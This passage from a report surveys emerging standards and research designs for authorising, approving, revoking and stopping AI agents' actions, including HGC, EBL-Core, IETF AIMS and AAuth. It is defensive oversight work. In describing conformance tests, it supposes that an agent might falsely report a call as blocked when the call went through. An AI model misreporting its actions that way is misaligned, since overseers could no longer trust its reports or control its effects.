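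In HGC, a decision applies to one exact version of an action. Approval grants a single-use right to send it. Just before sending, the control system rechecks the agent's authority and permanently uses up that right. After a crash, it does not retry the request, even if the request never left the machine.

Majid follows a purchase through a change of provider:

1. A manager approves an order. The agent then changes the delivery address, so the manager has to decide again.
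2. The control system sends the newly approved order, but the connection fails before a reply arrives. The system records the outcome as unknown and blocks any order that might duplicate this one.
3. The company switches to a new agent. The control system prevents the old one from sending anything more.
4. The new agent proposes the same purchase under a new identifier. The control system holds it, because a new identifier does not settle what happened to the first order.
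5. A query to the purchasing system finds the first order, and the control system drops the second.

Majid acknowledges that one-time approvals, audit records and crash recovery are not new. He adds the requirement that decisions, used-up rights and unknown outcomes keep their meaning when the provider changes. This can delay legitimate work because, by default, one lost reply blocks every action that HGC controls in the same job. The company can narrow the block, but only after somebody defines which actions conflict.

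He proposes 13 conformance tests. One changes the details of an order after approval. Another crashes the control system before it uses up the right to send, after it uses up that right but before it sends, and after it sends. The tester must observe the receiving system as well as the control system's records, because an agent might report that a call was blocked when it went through. One test requires an allowed action to succeed, since a system that refused everything could pass many of the others.

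Majid has not yet reported an implementation or any measurements, and his safety arguments assume complete mediation. HGC also covers only one control system. If company A's agent delegates to company B's, the two companies' control systems would have to coordinate their permissions and their blocks on uncertain actions. Majid leaves this coordination to later work. The design is therefore more complete for changing suppliers than for working with other companies.

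### A profile for the last check before an action

Wu and colleagues' profile, EBL-Core, covers the last point at which a system can stop an action. It sets out what must be true before the system grants authority for one fully specified action. The grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", all of which are final. A product that conforms to EBL-Core therefore cannot use "revoked" for a suspension that somebody might lift.

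EBL-Core also separates a root policy from an operational one. The operational policy can require more evidence than the root policy but cannot remove or reinterpret what the root policy requires. For example, a department could add a second approval for large orders but could not drop the approval the company already requires.

In tests, a small reference program for money transfers gave the specified result in all 34 fixed cases and in 15 further checks, which included altered inputs and changes in a grant's status. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one success. A further 100 races between using a grant and revoking it all ended in a valid state.

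These results show that the rules are precise enough to run as software. They are weak evidence that different companies' products would agree, because one team wrote both the rules and the software. The program also kept its grants in one machine's memory, so it avoided the difficulty of sharing a record among many machines. Wu and colleagues leave agreement between independently developed products to future studies.

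### The main efforts in late 2026

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is the US government's broad effort on standards for agents. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a narrower project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The centre planned to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. It was considering existing standards, including MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs verifiable identities.

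The project would start with agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. It could help A manage its own purchasing agent, but not an unfamiliar agent from B. NIST also began a series of posts on agent identity. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October.

The IETF's work is more detailed. Its working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) deals with how running programs, or "workloads", prove their identity to one another. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload and describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS combines existing standards: identifiers from WIMSE or SPIFFE, access tokens from OAuth and revocation notices from the Shared Signals Framework. By 9 September,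 the WIMSE group had adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group can now revise the text, but adoption does not make it a standard.

Under the July version of AIMS, which preceded adoption, the model must never have access to the agent's credentials. If a user clicks "approve" in the agent's own window, the agent still needs a grant from the authorisation server. The revocation rules are less exact. A service that receives a notice must apply it "without undue delay", but the text sets no specific time limit that a test could check, and subscribing to the notices is optional. Kasselman and colleagues also left out a policy format because they consider policies too specific to each deployment, so AIMS has no common form for A's budget or seller list.

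Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two independently developed proposals are both called AAuth. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) extends OAuth for agents that people reach by phone or text message, where the usual OAuth steps do not work. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) defines a new protocol, which has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

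Both AAuth proposals are individual drafts. Anyone may submit one, and the IETF labels such drafts "not endorsed by the IETF" and says they have "no formal standing". Campbell's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) has the same label, although it has co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion in a working group does not change this status.

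The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a specification called AARM (Autonomous Action Runtime Management) for checking agents' actions as they run.

| Effort | Type | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper | Proposed demonstration project | Comment period ended on 2 April |
| AIMS | Guide to combining existing standards | Working-group draft, not a standard |
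| Hardt's AAuth | New protocol | Individual draft with no official standing, expires 29 March 2027 |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | OAuth extension | Expired individual draft with no official standing |
| Workload Authorization Grant | OAuth extension | Individual draft with no official standing |
| AARM | Specification for checks at run time | Industry specification |
| HGC | Research design | No reported implementation |
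| EBL-Core | Research profile | Reference program for money transfers |

### Existing standards or new protocols

Those who favour existing standards argue that agents are software and that the industry already knows how to identify software. According to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman described an "illusion that everything is new". Lombardo says in *Assembly Required* that the field has an "assembly gap", not a standards gap. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let programs connect by proving their identity through existing standards instead of using fixed keys. Reusing standards also preserves what engineers have learned from attacks on OAuth.

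Hardt argues that OAuth's model of identity does not suit agents. Each service issues its own identifier for a program, so GitHub does not recognise an identifier issued by Google. This worked when developers chose a few services in advance and registered with each, but an agent may choose a service during a task. SPIFFE and WIMSE can identify the agent, but in Hardt's view they work only within one enterprise. AAuth gives each agent an identifier and a published key that any service can check without prior registration. *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* describes AAuth as a better "clean-sheet substrate" than OAuth for agents, and notes that a later version added "missions", which record an agent's approved task.

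The disagreement matters most when an unfamiliar agent contacts a service. The Workload Authorization Grant handles this case within OAuth. A service sets up its authorisation server once to trust the platform that hosts the agents, and the server can then accept agents from that platform without registering each one first. AAuth can identify an agent without that setup, although the service must still decide what an unfamiliar agent may do. C already has a contract with A, so AAuth would save it little work. A small website that receives agents from hundreds of platforms would benefit more.

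Reusing existing standards also involves unfinished work. The July text of AIMS lists 40 normative references (documents needed to understand or implement it), 11 of which were still drafts. Lombardo acknowledges gaps, including approval in the middle of a task. The existing OpenID protocol for this expects the agent's side to start the request. A new draft would instead let C issue a signed challenge when a particular payment needs approval. The authorisation server would then obtain the approval and issue a token for that payment only. Lombardo sees this as a targeted extension of OAuth, but C would still have to build and test it.

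Some WIMSE participants also had doubts. At the June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards", because it did not explain clearly how WIMSE and OAuth fit together. According to the IETF's minutes from July, one participant opposed adoption because the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that all agents are workloads.

This dispute is mostly about how an agent proves its identity and gets a token. AIMS has no policy format, and Hardt does not offer missions as a policy language. Whichever approach is adopted, A and C will still have to agree on what counts towards a 500-dollar limit.

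### The argument for a common standard

The case for a standard begins with the premise that agents work across organisations. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes authorisation relationships that may cross organisational boundaries, and Lombardo calls agents "cross-domain by default", but gives no figures on how much work crosses company boundaries. Many companies could keep their agents on one supplier's platform, where the supplier's private conventions would be enough. However, such a company may later want to change suppliers, and HGC shows how the company's approvals could change meaning when it switches.

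The second premise is that limits are lost if they cannot be passed along with the work. Three partners can prevent this with private agreements, such as a weekly cap at C. But if 20 companies all dealt with one another, they would need 190 agreements, compared with 20 implementations of one standard.

Limits that travel with a token also reveal information. A seller list attached to a token shows B where A buys its supplies. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, raises a similar concern that the people behind agents may lose privacy when services identify the agents. A third-party caveat would at least keep the seller list in A's own system.

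A standard also has to define primitives without fixing companies' rules. HGC permits one company to require a manager's approval for every order and another to let software approve routine ones. But even a neutral mechanism needs details specific to each trade. For purchases, somebody must define which fields an approval covers and which orders might be duplicates. Majid calls such a definition a capability profile, and software releases and medical records would need their own. Companies can agree on a general hold quite quickly, but it is of little use to purchasing staff until the companies also agree on the profile.

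The last premise, that outsiders can test compliance, is only partly true. They can test whether a product sends an order twice or accepts an expired token, but not whether A's agent has another way to buy things. Certification is useful evidence about the product, but A still has to inspect its own installation.

### What a standard could cost

Setting a standard too early could lock in a poor design. The changes in A2A 1.0 were inconvenient for its users, but they would have been much harder to make if laws or insurance contracts had required the old format. Waiting is also risky, because a company whose limits exist only in one supplier's settings may have to rebuild them to switch suppliers. Version numbers reduce both problems. Majid and Kroehl would both let software ignore an unknown field only if the field is optional.

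A flaw in a common standard could also expose every company that follows it. Private designs have flaws too, and fewer people review them. Independent implementations can reveal mistakes in a specification, but Majid points out that two adapters built on the same code are not independent. The bar-capsule adapters had passed their tests because the example guardian contained the same error as they did.

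A large standard would be expensive for small developers to implement. Hardt's draft is 164 pages long, and Yaroslav Rosomakho, a co-author of AIMS, told the WIMSE group that it was hard to keep track of "dozens of Drafts and Standards". A framework like AIMS can show developers which documents they need, but it would help more to require only a few checks and make delegation and attestation optional. Otherwise small developers may have to buy the enforcement point from a large vendor.

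Large vendors may also shape the standard to suit their own products. AIMS has six authors, who work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. MCP came from Anthropic and A2A from Google (Trent, 2026, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*). Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, calls the competition among agent protocols a "land grab", though he runs two companies in the field.

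These companies have the engineers and the operating experience that a workable standard needs. Outsiders can see and challenge the companies' choices through the IETF's open drafts and published minutes. But reading every draft and attending every meeting takes time that large companies can spare more easily. Public conformance tests would help smaller companies, because a customer could check a vendor's claims without having taken part in the negotiations.

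### How the primitives compare

Some primitives need only a signature check, while others need companies to keep a common counter or list up to date. This shared record makes a standard harder to apply, because the companies must also agree on who keeps it and what happens when it is unreachable.

| Primitive | Shared meaning | Existing standards | Testability | Need for shared state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
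| Permission check | High for "allow" and "deny", low for other verdicts and the names of actions | AuthZEN's API is final | High: send a request and see whether the action happens | Low, unless the rule depends on totals or earlier actions |
| Signed authorisation and delegation | High for holder, audience and expiry, low for conditions | OAuth has standards for tokens and exchange, but macaroons have none | High: present altered, expired and misdirected tokens | Low, except for single-use tokens |
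| Rate limit | Medium: services count requests differently | An IETF draft covers advertising limits, not setting them | High: send too many requests | Medium: one service's machines must share a counter |
| Budget | Medium for money, low for model tokens and computation | No common standard for limits that a customer sets | Medium: tests need simultaneous payments and lost replies | High: everyone who spends must use one ledger or hold a separate share |
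| Revocation | High for one token, low for derived authority and work already under way | RFC 7009, the Bitstring Status List and the Shared Signals Framework | Medium: a test must reach every gateway | High: every enforcement point needs the current status |
| Approval | Low: one action, one category or a whole session | No common standard for what an approval covers | Medium: tests need parallel actions and altered orders | Medium: the gate must record pending and used approvals |
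| Stop | Low: "stopped" may not include actions already under way | No common standard for what "stopped" means | Medium: tests must look for late effects | High: every machine doing the work must take part |
| Rules on earlier actions and data labels | Low, except for a label that marks text as data | No common standard | Medium for known cases, low for missing rules | High: the gate needs the history or the labels |
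| Signed receipts | Medium: the signature is clear, but "allow" does not mean the action happened | Individual drafts only | High for altered receipts, low for actions that left none | Medium: an outside log must show the latest receipt |
| Attestation | Medium: it identifies software, not good behaviour | RFC 9334 defines the roles | Medium: software tests cannot rule out physical attacks | Medium: verifiers need current lists of approved software and stolen keys |
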